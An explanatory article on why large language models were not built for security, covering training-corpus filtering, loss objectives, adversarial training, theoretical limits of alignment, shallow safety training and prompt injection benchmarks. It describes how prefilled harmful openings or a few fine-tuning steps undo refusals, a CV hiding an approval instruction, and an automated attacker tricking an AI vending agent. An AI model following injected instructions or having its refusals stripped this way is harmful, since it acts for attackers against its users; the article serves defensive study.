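# Why large language models were not designed for security, and how their training data exposes them to malicious content

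## What is a language model trained on, and what would it mean to design one for security?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers use LLMs to build chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks with software tools). An LLM learns from trillions of words, usually taken from the public web. The web contains encyclopedia articles, recipes and research papers, but also malware, insecure code, leaked passwords, private records, propaganda and many errors. A common complaint, made in some form by security agencies and in academic surveys, is that LLMs were not designed for security and that their training data exposes them to this harmful and incorrect material.

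The complaint tends to combine four things that need separate evidence: what is on the web, what survives into the training text, what the model learns, and what a product will output. A measurement of one is weak evidence about the others. For example, the source code of a virus may be on a public web page and never reach a training set. It may reach a training set without the model learning anything usable from it. And a model that could reproduce the code may be part of a product that won't output it.

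### Predicting the next token

An LLM handles text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "Your password must contain at least eight", a half-trained model might give "characters" a probability of 40 per cent, "letters" 15 per cent and "bananas" almost nothing. If the training document continues with "characters", the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word slightly more probable in that context. It repeats this at each position in the corpus, the whole collection of training documents.

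Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answers. This makes training on the web affordable, but it also means that the model trains in the same way on a true sentence, a false one and a line of ransomware. The method is also very general. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, point out that almost any task can be written as a passage to continue, such as "The cat sat on the mat translated to French is".

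This first and largest stage is pretraining. Post-training then uses far less data to turn a text predictor into something that answers questions and declines some of them. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model that the company trained from scratch, describes the early stages as supplying "broad predictive competence and knowledge" while leaving open how the model should behave. The company determines that behaviour afterwards through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and strengthens whatever produced the better ones. One of the three specialist models it trained this way was for helpfulness and safety. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, states that LLMs began as engines for extending a block of text, and that their ability to follow instructions emerged as a useful by-product rather than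 a mechanism someone built in.

### One page's route into a corpus

A security researcher might publish a blog post that explains, with code, how a strain of ransomware encrypts files. Such a post is dual-use because both defenders and attackers can learn from it. Penedo and colleagues documented each step by which such a page could enter FineWeb, an open corpus from the company Hugging Face.

A security blog post's route into training data begins with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. Its crawler downloads the post and stores the raw page. Penedo and colleagues then extract the article text with a program called trafilatura, which discards most of the menus and boilerplate. Next they check the page's address against a blocklist of adult sites, which does not include the security blog. They keep the page if a language classifier gives it a score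 of at least 0.65 for English. They then use rules from an earlier corpus, MassiveText, to remove text that repeats itself too much or does not look like ordinary prose. About 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl passed these filters.

The next step is deduplication. A program computes fingerprints from each page's overlapping five-word sequences, groups pages that are at least roughly 75 per cent alike, and keeps one from each group at random. Penedo and colleagues first tried this across all 96 snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models trained on them. In one snapshot from 2013, they found that the 10 per cent of the text they had kept was worse than the 90 per cent they had removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately and kept 20 trillion tokens. If Common Crawl captured the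 ransomware post in thirty snapshots, the post can therefore enter FineWeb thirty times.

The last filters check a page's form. One, which Penedo and colleagues borrowed from the older corpus C4, drops any page that contains a curly bracket. This removes the post if it includes code in C or JavaScript, but not if it gives the same explanation in plain prose. Other rules remove pages on which very few lines end in punctuation or most lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses in the remaining 15 trillion tokens before releasing the data. A developer's training program then splits the text into tokens, and the model is trained to predict the post's few thousand tokens among trillions of others.

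At most two of these steps addressed the harm a page might do: the blocklist of adult sites and the anonymising, which protects privacy. Neither affects what the ransomware post explains. Penedo and colleagues chose filters by training over 70 small models on variants of the data and comparing their scores on tests of common sense and academic knowledge. This procedure would have given them no reason to choose a filter that removed every piece of malware but left those scores unchanged.

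Other builders check for more. The makers of C4 discarded any page with a word from a "bad words" list, and those of Dolma, another open corpus, added filters for toxic language. Microsoft AI's figures give a sense of how such checks sit among the rest:

- The company's own crawler and parser supplied about 1.2 trillion pages.
- Filters for company policy, adult content and blocklisted domains, along with the removal of pages that overlapped with a separate PDF collection, cut this to 794 billion.
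- Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies about 190 billion.
- For general web pages in English, a quality model discarded the bottom 70 per cent, and after further rules on form roughly 4.6 billion documents remained.

Microsoft AI also filtered the entire corpus for safety and personal data before training. The only published count for the early filters combines several reasons for removal, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 400 billion discarded pages were dangerous. Later filtering for repetition and quality made deeper cuts. Quality and harm overlap slightly because Microsoft AI scores factual accuracy, among other properties, which presumably removes some falsehoods but would not remove an accurate description of how to break into a server.

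### The open corpora and their sizes

Research on training data relies on a few open corpora because outsiders can inspect them. Companies often treat their training data recipes as trade secrets, as Penedo and colleagues complain, even when they publish the finished model. Common Crawl is the source of much of the rest of the open data. C4 is a cleaned version of a single Common Crawl snapshot, and the Pile combines one filtered snapshot with text from other sources.

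The Stack is a dataset of source code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. To build it, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) collected 220.92 million repository names and downloaded 137.36 million of the repositories. These contained 51.76 billion files, of which only about a tenth were unique. They then kept code written in 30 programming languages and released under licences that permit nearly unrestricted reuse. Removing near-copies from this code eliminated 38.6 per cent of the files and more than half of the volume. Kocetkov and colleagues list malicious code in training data as an ethical concern, because a model trained on it might produce unsafe programs.

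| Corpus | What it holds | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Raw web pages since 2007 | Petabytes, in 100 snapshots by 2024 |
| C4 | English text from one 2019 snapshot | 172 billion tokens |
| The Pile | Mixed sources, including one snapshot | 800 gigabytes; 340 billion tokens |
| FineWeb | English text from 96 snapshots at release | 15 trillion tokens in 2024 |
| The Stack | Source code under permissive licences | 3.1 terabytes; 317 million files |

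*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and describes a code collection of about 880 gigabytes and 250 billion tokens. At that rate of 3.5 bytes per token, The Stack would contain roughly 900 billion tokens. Plain English averages around four bytes per token, which would put C4 near 0.7 terabytes and FineWeb's first release near 60 terabytes. These conversions are good only for orders of magnitude, since The Pile's size and token count imply fewer than 2.5 bytes per token.

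Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts its model's pretraining data at 12.5 trillion tokens, and estimates that the same text would exceed 15 trillion under any of the tokenizers it used for comparison. Recent disclosures run to tens of trillions of tokens. Microsoft AI reports 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in a shorter stage after it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists 36 trillion for a model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, about two hundred times the size of C4. Many developers publish no figure, so larger training sets may well exist.

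### What security engineers mean by design

Engineers who design a system for security start with a threat model, which states what needs protection, who might attack it and what that attacker can do. For an online shop, the threat model would include a stranger who can type anything into the search box. The engineers then look for security boundaries, which are separations that the system enforces no matter what input arrives. Hardening means changing the system so that it keeps working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. For instance, engineers harden a browser by feeding it millions of malformed files and fixing the bugs that make it crash.

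A website's search box shows how software can keep commands separate from data. If a careless programmer pastes a visitor's text straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases, the visitor can type a quotation mark followed by their own command and make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the command with a placeholder and passing the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database has already determined what the command is, so the text cannot become part of it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that this holds regardless of the input. Browsers enforce a similar boundary when they stop a script on one website from reading a visitor's pages on another.

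The web's databases were not safe from the beginning either. David C puts the peak of SQL injection around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He says a decade of breaches led to better defaults, which have since made the attack rare. A good deal of ordinary software could therefore fairly be described as "not designed for security" in its early years. It matters more whether engineers can add a boundary once they see the need for one.

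### Three claims inside one

In these terms the complaint about LLMs splits into three claims, and each could be false while the others hold.

In security, data is untrusted if people outside the system's control can write it, whether or not its content is harmful. Training data collected from web pages is therefore untrusted almost by definition. *ChatGPT and large language models*, written for the NCSC by David C and Paul J in March 2023, says the volume of data makes it impossible to filter out all offensive or inaccurate content before training. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that toxic and private text gets in because developers cannot audit corpora of this size. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that models absorb such text because pretraining is unsupervised.

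Both surveys assert this in a few sentences, without estimating how much bad text there is. The 2024 survey also classes the problem under "malicious contributors", which blurs the difference between ordinary harmful text and data poisoning, where somebody plants text in order to change a model. Most harmful text in a corpus was presumably posted for other readers and then collected by a crawler, so claims about poisoning need their own evidence. Some training text also comes from sources other than the raw web. Microsoft AI licensed books and journals from publishers. Arcee AI's page *Trinity Large* gives 17 trillion training tokens for that model, over 8 trillion of them synthetic, meaning that software generated them. Synthetic text gives a developer more control, but if the model that wrote it learned from the web, the developer still has to consider whether that model's training data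 can be trusted.

The pretraining objective includes no adversary. The training program compares a prediction with the next token and adjusts the parameters in the same way whether or not an attacker is present. Researchers had known for years that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network fail, so ignorance does not explain the omission. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes et al., 2023) traces research on such changes to images back to 2013. It also describes how LLMs' ability to generate text creates threats such as phishing and malware, developers respond with measures such as training on human feedback and red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), and the gaps in those measures become new vulnerabilities.

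This part of the complaint is out of date when applied to a whole product. Microsoft AI trains for safety and red-teams its models throughout development. ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* reports that the American and British cyber security agencies issued joint guidelines, endorsed by agencies in 16 other countries, that ask developers to make security a primary concern. The narrower claim that resistance to attack comes from separate work around or after pretraining is still accurate, and experiments are needed to show how well that resistance holds.

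A parameterised SQL query separates instructions from data by giving the data a slot whose contents can never act as a command. According to David C, current LLMs have no such slot. A developer's instructions and a stranger's web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. *Security and Risk Implications of Transformer-Based Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, also traces the core difficulty to the use of natural language for both instructions and data, which classical computing keeps apart. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text inside a document as an instruction. Developers can train a model to give priority to its proper instructions. David C expects this to make attacks harder, but doubts that it will ever be a fix like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection.

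This third claim is the best supported as a description of how the models work. It does not depend on malicious content in the corpus, since a model trained only on vetted textbooks would have the same weakness. Cleaning the data would therefore not make the boundaries firmer. For that, David C advises putting the limits in ordinary software outside the model, and considering leaving LLMs out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

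## Why does training for accuracy leave a model open to attack?

Pretraining lowers a single number, the loss. For each token in the corpus, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm and reverses the sign. The loss is the average of the results:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and θ represents the model's parameters. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.01 adds 4.61. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, commonly uses the same token-by-token sum (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

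### One reward for a recipe, an exploit and a falsehood

Suppose a half-trained model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.20 in three documents. In a recipe, "simmer the sauce for ten" continues with "minutes". In a blog post about ransomware, "the program then encrypts every" continues with "file". On a page of trivia, "humans use only ten per cent of their" continues with "brains", which is a myth. The loss is 1.61 in all three, and it falls to 0.69 in all three if training raises each probability to 0.50. The correction at 0.20 is also equally strong in each, because the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for the correct token is the probability minus one, or −0.80. A model that gave "brains" a probability of 0.01 because the claim is untrue would have a loss of 4.61 on that token.

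The corpus also contains pages that debunk the myth. A model lowers its loss most by learning the myth, the correction and the signs that distinguish the two kinds of page, so it won't necessarily repeat the myth whenever the subject comes up. But because every token carries equal reward, the model learns to tell true from false, or harmless from dangerous, only as far as this helps it predict text, and the objective doesn't make it act on the difference.

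Averaging the loss also matters for security, because it hides rare failures. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, but on one token in a million its prediction is so wrong that the loss is 15. That failure raises the average by only 0.000013, so training puts almost no pressure on the model to fix it, and a tester who watches the average will not notice it. An ordinary user may never type the text that causes the failure, but an attacker will search for that text.

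### Training for the worst case

Researchers in image recognition wrote down an objective that does include an attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first specify a set S of changes that the attacker may make to an image, and then train against the most damaging change in the set:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

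In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the change. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y), without the maximum. The procedure in the formula, called adversarial training, alternates between searching for the permitted change that most raises the loss on an image and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered image. For photographs, S usually allows every pixel to shift by a small fixed amount, too little for a person to notice.

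This approach is attractive because, if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change within S will fool the network, even one produced by an attack that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues contrast this guarantee with earlier defences that worked against particular known attacks but offered no assurance against new ones.

Training a network to resist attacks means computing new attacks at every update, and may also require more data, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. If each attack takes ten steps, an update needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that the network also had to be considerably larger than accuracy on unaltered inputs required. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89 per cent accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On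 CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46 per cent, and they believed no one had done better against so broad a range of attacks.

Carrying this over to language is difficult for reasons beyond computing power. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after every pixel has changed slightly, so its label stays correct. In text, adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while replacing every word. Distance between texts is therefore a poor guide to which changes S should allow. Tsipras and colleagues call the choice of this set a "domain specific question" even for images. Besides, someone attacking a chatbot can write whatever they like, not just small edits to an existing text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token passages, and because tokens do not vary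 smoothly as pixel values do, a search through them cannot simply follow a gradient.

Pretraining also has no fixed correct answer for altered text. If an attacker changes the start of a document, the most likely next token may change too, and the corpus doesn't establish what the model should then predict. Developers who train language models against attacks therefore do so mostly in post-training, where they can use a task to define what counts as a failure, such as sending a private file to an outsider.

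### Accuracy from fragile clues

Even a developer with the resources for worst-case training might lose accuracy by using it. Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task to show how. The correct label is either +1 or −1. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time. The other 10,000 features are noise with a standard deviation of 1, each shifted by 0.04 towards the correct label. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the correct label more than 99 per cent of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it.

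An attacker who can move every feature by 0.08 turns each shift of +0.04 into −0.04. The average then gives the wrong label more than 99 per cent of the time. The reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1, barely moves. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of δ without the attack has an accuracy of at most 19δ under it, so one that is normally 99 per cent accurate falls to 19 per cent or less. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95 per cent with or without the attacker. They also prove that a standard linear method finds this safer classifier by minimising the worst-case loss, but not by minimising the average loss.

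Their experiments with real images gave similar but less consistent results. Adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, but reduced it when the researchers used the full datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". It argues that the classes in standard image datasets lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and that the limits of existing training methods are more to blame.

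Neither paper tested language models, so the 19 per cent figure should not be applied beyond the toy task. The account of ordinary training plausibly does apply to language models. On that account, training uses any clue that improves prediction, however easily somebody could forge it. The disagreement about whether a better classifier exists does not affect this account. In text, a forgeable clue might be the official tone of a message, which usually goes with genuine instructions.

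### Making a behaviour rare does not put it out of reach

Developers rely on post-training to make bad outputs unlikely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that unlikely is not enough. (Alignment here means training a model towards the behaviour its developers want.) They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1, very bad, to +1, very good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

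P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. One can think of them as what the model learned from different parts of its training data. Before the model receives a prompt, P₋ has weight α, which good post-training makes tiny.

A prompt changes the components' weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component are multiplied by the ratio of the prompt's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of some prompt is about 150 times likelier under P₋. The odds are roughly 1 in 6,700 after one sentence, 1 in 45 after two, and 3 to 1 in favor of the ill-behaved component after three. If its starting weight is above zero, a long enough prompt of this kind will make the ill-behaved component dominate.

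Wolf and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a bound. If γ is the highest average score that the ill-behaved component ever reaches, some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ, and its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

β measures how different the two components remain with each new sentence. It is a lower limit on their KL divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio just described. In the example above, β is 5, since e⁵ is about 150. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only 6.9/β sentences, or about 1.4 in this example. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε set to 0.1, those values give bounds of one to seven sentences.

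Common precautions force an attacker to write a longer prompt, but a long enough prompt still works. A fixed opening text that tells the model to behave lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's early refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences to the required prompt. For a hundred answers and a β of 5, that is less than one sentence.

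How much this proves depends on the assumptions. A language model gives practically every string of text some probability above zero, so requiring α to be positive excludes very little. If that were the only condition, the theorem would imply far more than is plausible. The most important assumption is that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text grows. The theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and it assumes that each sentence has a true behaviour score and that the model's parameters stay fixed during use. Whether real models divide up in this way is an empirical question that Wolf and colleagues leave for future work.

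The researchers could not extract a true ill-behaved component from a model, so they tested the theory using separate copies fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. The target was Llama 2 13B chat, an open, safety-trained model from Meta. It lost its good behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate, and an opening text that urged good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much milder than writing malware. β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version without that training. The researchers conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more sharply separate, and so easier to single out.

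The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists and sets an upper bound on its length, but even a short prompt can be very hard to find, particularly for an outsider who cannot inspect or retrain the model. The score covers only the next sentence, and one hostile sentence is much less than a working program. The theorem does not cover a product that blocks suspicious accounts, checks actions before they run or refuses long inputs, and Wolf and colleagues mention a limit on prompt length as a possible guardrail. The theorem also does not apply to a behaviour that has been removed from the model altogether, which some developers attempt by removing the relevant documents before pretraining.

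### What post-training changes

Two sets of experiments suggest that post-training mostly did not erase what the tested models had already learned. If it had, Wolf and colleagues' argument would matter less.

Qi and colleagues compared open models before and after safety training on 330 harmful requests. The trained models refused in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. When they started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Even a model that has only learned to predict text continues an apology as a refusal, because such text usually continues that way.

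Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how an answer starts. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer, and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. The safety-trained models had little protection after the opening. When the first few tokens of the answer were harmful, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to more than half.

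Training leaves a model open to attack because the examples rarely show it how to recover once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write model answers for fine-tuning hardly ever write one that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model receives scores for answers it generates itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the bad openings from which it would need to recover. Further training can also quickly undo the refusals a model has learned. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. Six updates are hardly enough to teach a model a body of dangerous knowledge, so it must already have contained most of what it then produced.

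Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside much smaller networks, where they could specify exactly what a model had learned. They pretrained a model to count letters in a string, mainly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b's on examples that nearly always contained one more b than a. The model took a shortcut by continuing to count a's and adding a small correction, which the researchers call a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original skill.

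The researchers tested the same idea on models that write short children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again, comparing them with a model never trained on twists before. One of the suppressed models and the comparison model both started with twists in 12 per cent of their stories. The suppressed model had kept a head start in relearning despite the fine-tuning, and after 30 updates it wrote twists in 56 per cent of its stories, against 31 per cent for the comparison model. By 3,000 updates the comparison model had slightly overtaken it.

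These are small models with gentle fine-tuning, and the conclusion is weaker outside those conditions. Jain and colleagues found that larger updates could change the underlying computation in some of their settings. Qi and colleagues showed that training on answers that begin badly and then turn into refusals extends the protection further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting safety examples in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe text across a response, compared with a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a network's internal state still signals harmfulness well into a harmful answer, and that the signal becomes clearer as the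 answer grows. The signal is easiest to read at the special markers that introduce the assistant's turn, and a developer could use it to stop the answer.

Shallow protection is therefore a common result of certain training methods, and developers can deepen it. Deeper protection still works by suppressing the underlying knowledge, though, and none of these studies shows that the knowledge is gone. Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted on purpose, can also survive post-training.

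### Prompt injection and the confusable deputy

A model that responds politely can still follow instructions from the wrong person, and prompt injection exploits this. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV that tells the system to approve it, and the model may follow that sentence instead of the recruiter's request.

He argues that this goes deeper than SQL injection because an LLM has no built-in distinction between commands and data for a fix to enforce. A parameterised query works because the database already makes that distinction. He notes that the same reasoning helped with other old flaws. For example, some processors can tag memory by purpose, which counters attacks that smuggle commands into space reserved for data. Inside an LLM, however, "there is only ever 'next token'". Chat products mark where the developer's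 text ends and the user's begins, but the markers are tokens too, and only training determines how much weight the model gives them. The pretraining loss doesn't help either, because it scores each token by the text before it, regardless of who wrote that text.

David C prefers to call an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with special permissions that someone without those permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with an LLM they can only reduce how often the confusion happens and how much damage it does. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can use a tool, developers should assume an attacker could do as much harm as they could with direct access to that tool.

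This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee that a model will resist attack. It is a weaker basis for predicting how often attacks will succeed, because a distinction that a model has learned may still be very reliable, just as people learn to tell an order from a quotation without a label. David C writes that prompt injection may "never be totally mitigated", and he limits the claim about missing boundaries to current models. It is still unclear how low training can push the failure rate, and whether a low rate is good enough when an attacker can keep trying.

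### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can train a model to put its proper instructions first, and they can also label outside material before the model reads it. David C cites work at Microsoft in which this labelling made injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that search for known attack phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

The most ambitious approach returns to adversarial training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to find weaknesses in other models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trained it together with a variety of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a real failure and the defenders for resisting while still completing their original task. Completing the task matters because a model that refused everything would be safe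 but useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

Training against GPT-Red closely resembles the worst-case objective of Mądry and colleagues, but it uses a language model to search for attacks. They could search with calculus because their attacks were small pixel changes. GPT-Red can use any text it can generate, which avoids the problem of defining S but loses the guarantee, since the defender learns to resist only the attacks GPT-Red finds. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, trained this way, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. GPT-Red also found successful indirect attacks on the older GPT-5.1 in more scenarios than human testers did. In a trial on a vending machine run by an AI agent, it achieved all three of its goals, including buying a 100-dollar item for 50 cents.

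### What the newest figures measure

Developers now publish robustness figures with each major model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) report Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, including those on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures for GPT-6 Sol that it attributes to OpenAI, which are converted here from robustness into successful attacks. Direct injection is addressed to the model, while indirect injection is hidden in material that the model reads. Each developer published the figures for its own model, except those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which a competitor published.

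| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, without product safeguards | 3.7% | The Decoder |
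| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, with product safeguards | 0% of 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's direct injection test | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows come from different tests, so we cannot use them to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude Opus 5. The Gray Swan results show a large improvement, which undermines any claim that current models are easy to hijack because they lack a built-in boundary. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the September model resists prompt injection even better.

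A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Opus 5's rate rises from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent when the attacker has fifteen attempts, and a real attacker may have thousands of targets. GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate is about one success in 35, and indirect attacks matter most for an agent that reads web pages and email. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. A fixed set of scenarios also can't capture how attackers adapt to a defence once they know about it.

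Resisting injection is also separate from refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual product safeguards.

Tests by outsiders show worse results, though they cover older models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes an evaluation of 15 commercial models by Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the result. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while attacks over whole conversations succeeded between 7.89 and 88.30 per cent of the time. For eight models, the two rates differed by more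 than 15 percentage points. Cisco tested base models without the protective software included in finished products. It also tried to elicit content such as hate speech, which suggests that the test mixed injection with ordinary attempts to get around refusals. The results are more useful as a reason to distrust single-message figures than as an estimate of how today's products would perform.

### Limits outside the model

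The browser figure of zero for Opus 5 is for the model combined with the software around it. The Decoder describes two layers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions before they happen. The Space Lab adds that the second layer is a separate classifier. Requiring an attacker to get past the model and both layers is an improvement, but a learned classifier can also make mistakes, and it does not enforce a security boundary as a parameterised query does.

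David C recommends firmer limits in ordinary software, and he passes on a rule for them from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes material from some party, its permissions should drop to those of that party. An assistant would then have no access to payment tools or private files while it read email from strangers. A hidden instruction could still distort the assistant's summary of a message, but it could not make the assistant send money. The rule makes the assistant less convenient, since people often want one so that it can act on their email.

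## How much malware, exploit code and insecure code is in the training data?

A training corpus can contain working malware, such as source code for a program that encrypts a victim's files. It can also contain security writing that both defenders and attackers read, such as vulnerability reports, tutorials and archives of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). And it can contain ordinary programs with flaws their developers never noticed, such as a shop website whose search box is open to SQL injection.

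Researchers have measured malware by counting what a virus scanner detects, and flawed programs by counting files that someone later fixed. The reports on The Stack, the main family of open code corpora, give no count of writing about security, and the counts they do give are easy to misread.

### Scanning The Stack for malware

Kocetkov and colleagues released the first version of The Stack in 2022 without fully scanning it for malware. They removed a handful of repositories that had triggered an internal security tool during the download, warned users that malicious code might remain, and asked them to report any they found. They also left out binary files, which include compiled programs, so the dataset could contain malware as source code or scripts but not in the compiled form in which much malware reaches victims.

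More detections followed The Stack's release. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, scans every file on its site with ClamAV, a free antivirus program, whenever somebody uploads a change (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). A member of its staff, clem (2023), pointed out the resulting warning on The Stack's page in *This dataset has 86 files that have been marked as unsafe*. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), the report on a model trained on The Stack, reports 654 unsafe files, which the team removed before releasing version 1.2 of the dataset. The release notes by Kocetkov and colleagues describe this removal as "not exhaustive". The two figures may count different things, because a dataset's uploaded files are often large containers holding many source files.

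The second version of The Stack had a proper malware scan. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) ran ClamAV over the source code, pull requests (proposed changes to code), notebooks and bug discussions. They added unofficial malware signatures from SaneSecurity, except those with a high risk of false alarms. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or about one in 11,000.

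A signature is a description of malware that somebody has already analysed. It may be the fingerprint of a whole file, or a sequence of bytes with gaps for the parts that vary. Signatures work well on unaltered copies of known malware, but they often miss new malware, or known malware whose variables have been renamed and functions reordered. A model could still learn malicious techniques from the programs they miss. Code corpora contain source code, which a signature taken from the compiled program will not usually match.

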